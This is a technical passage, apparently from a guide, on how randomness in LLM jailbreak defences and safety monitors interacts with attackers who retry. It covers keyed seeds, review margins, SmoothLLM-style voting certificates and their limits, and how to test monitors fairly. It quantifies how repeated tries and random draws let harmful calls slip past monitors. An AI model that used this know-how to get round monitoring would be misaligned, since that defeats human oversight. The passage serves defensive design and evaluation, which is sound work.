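Fresh random draws give each repeated request another chance, so secrecy alone doesn't stop attackers from succeeding by retrying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can directly make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attacks, and that a defence is often just as robust without it. But once someone finds an input that passes a deterministic monitor, it passes every time, and others can copy it.

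An operator can compute the random seed from a secret key and the exact input, so that an identical request gets the same draws each time and nobody without the key can predict them. Any change to the request produces new draws, so the operator still needs to limit the number of tries. Storing and reusing verdicts is more reliable than repeating the draws, because server load can change the model's outputs even when the seed is the same.

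### Sending close calls to review

The remaining weakness is that chance decides whether the monitor flags a call near the threshold. In the email monitor with ten re-runs and a threshold of four disagreements, 21% of harmful calls and 1.05% of harmless ones have exactly three disagreements. If the operator sends these calls to a person, the monitor catches or escalates 83% of harmful calls instead of 62%. But in a deployment with a million actions a day, this adds about 10,500 reviews a day.

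Drawing more samples first requires far fewer human reviews. Suppose the monitor draws ten more re-runs for each call with exactly three disagreements, and sends the call to a person only if those re-runs produce at least three more disagreements. This adds about 120 reviews of harmless calls a day, and the share of harmful calls caught or escalated still rises to 80%. Only about 1% of calls need the extra re-runs. The operator should confirm the number of reviews on real traffic.

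A review margin makes each try less likely to succeed, but random variation can still push a harmful call's score past the margin's edge. In this example, a harmful call still passes about 20% of the time, so five independent tries would have a 68% chance of at least one pass. The margin therefore works best alongside remembered verdicts and a limit on alarms.

### Voting over randomly changed prompts

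The defences above try to limit what an attacker gains from randomness, while SmoothLLM (2023) uses randomness to defend against the attack. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and gives every copy to the model. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response whose label matches the majority.

Like JailGuard, SmoothLLM relies on random changes breaking fragile attacks. Its original guarantee depended on *k*-instability, the assumption that an attack string fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell as more characters changed, but it never dropped abruptly to zero. One fitted curve levelled off at about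 4%.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, in which the attack still succeeds with probability at most *ε* after *k* or more changes. Let *X* be the number of changes that fall within the attack string. If the prompt has *L* characters, the attack string has *A* of them and the defence changes *D*, then

$$P(X=j)=\binom{A}{j}\binom{L-A}{D-j}\bigg/\binom{L}{D}$$

The chance *α* that one copy defeats the attack is at least (1 − *ε*) × *P*(*X* ≥ *k*). The chance that at least half of *N* copies defeat the attack is then

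$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters. They choose *k* = 6 and *ε* = 5% from their data. At least six changes fall in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so *α* is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of defence, but by this formula three copies give 98.6%.

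These figures depend on how *ε* was measured. The formula needs the rate for the particular string the attacker uses, but the fitted curves are averages over many attack strings. If the 5% came from one string in twenty that survives every change, voting would never stop that string. The last row of the retry table shows the same problem. The certificate also assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them during the vote.

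Later work extends the method in two ways. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first disrupt each copy and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, so that the model doesn't have to read garbled text. Their guarantee applies to any defence of this type. To refuse an attack with probability at least 1 − *ε*, it is enough that a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

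$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

A 95% guarantee requires a single-copy refusal rate of 89% with ten copies and 62% with 100. These figures come from a cautious bound, and an exact binomial calculation for ten copies requires only about 70%. Voting helps only when a single copy leads to a refusal more than half the time. If that rate is 40%, a vote over 11 copies lowers the chance of refusal to 25%.

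Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens from each copy instead of changing characters, and train the model to cope with the gaps. Their defence abstains when the vote is too close to support either verdict, which is a natural point to involve a reviewer. They report that on Llama 3 the defence reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2% and scored 94.1% on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters.

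### What a smoothing certificate covers

A certificate of this second type covers a limited number of edits. Suppose the user's text has *n* tokens, each copy keeps *k* of them, and an attacker edits *R*. The probability that a copy contains none of the edited tokens is

$$P_0=\binom{n-R}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The edits can affect only the copies that keep at least one edited token. These make up a fraction 1 − *P₀* of all copies, so the edits can lower the refusal rate by at most that much. The majority vote will still be to refuse if the original refusal rate is above ½ + (1 − *P₀*). If each copy keeps 10 of 50 tokens, the original rate must be above 70% for one edit, 86% for two and 99.6% for three, and no rate is high enough for four.

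Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition than this one, and it is not sufficient. It requires the gap between the two verdicts' shares to exceed 1 − 2*P₀*. If *P₀* is 0.5 and the model refuses 60% of copies, the gap of 0.2 meets their condition, but the edits could lower the refusal rate to 10%. An operator should therefore check the stricter condition before relying on a certified number of edits.

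None of these certificates would cover the planted email in the running example. Its plain-English instruction adds far more than three tokens and, as with JailGuard, would probably survive the random changes. The certificates also depend on the judge's labels being correct. Cheng and colleagues further assume that the attacker can't alter the fixed template around the user's text.

The guarantee also doesn't cover retries. If the defence has a 95% chance of stopping each try, an attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent tries. An operator who uses smoothing still needs to limit the number of tries, and each try requires one model run per copy.

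### Testing a monitor under repeated tries

In a fair test, every defence faces the same number of tries, set in advance. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the Vicuna model. One led the other by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. The email monitor should be tested with as many tries as the live system allows, and with remembered verdicts and suspensions switched on. The results should include both the share of harmful cases that pass at least once and the pass rate per try.

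The attacker in the test should also know how the defence works and be able to adapt, as in the tests of AttriGuard. If a defence uses randomness, evaluators should run the same test on a deterministic version to see whether the randomness contributes anything, as *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* recommends.

Repeating the same requests without an attack provides a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unmodified. With one response per request, none of the requests succeeded. With 100, all of them succeeded according to a check for refusal phrases, and half did according to a language model that also judged whether the response was specific and convincing. Comparing 100 tries of an attack with a single unmodified try would therefore overstate the attack's effect, because some successes would come from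 repetition alone.

More responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of safe responses as harmful would find at least one false success in 63% of sets of 100 safe responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured the effect of judge randomness by requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature at zero, both requirements gave the same success rate, so the difference came from the judge's randomness. The tests were small, and in some of them one changed verdict moved the success rate by 10 percentage points.

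Requiring ten unanimous verdicts helps remove judge noise, but it would measure risk poorly if each verdict came from a new response. An attack that succeeds on 90% of tries would meet this requirement only 35% of the time, although the attacker needs just one success. A better method is to have the judge, or a person, check each apparent success several times, and then count every case with at least one confirmed success.

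Smaller effects should be compared with the flip rate. Suppose a tester rewords 100 harmful calls that the email monitor flagged, and 45 now pass. With a 38% miss rate, about 38 of those calls would pass a second check without any rewording, and chance alone could easily produce 45. The tester should also recheck all 100 calls in their original form, and credit the rewording only with the difference between the two pass counts.

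Even if every attack in a test fails, the risk can be large when attackers can retry. After 300 independent failures, the success rate per try could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is at most 1% takes about 30,000 test tries with no successes. If the live system allows only ten tries, about 3,000 are enough.
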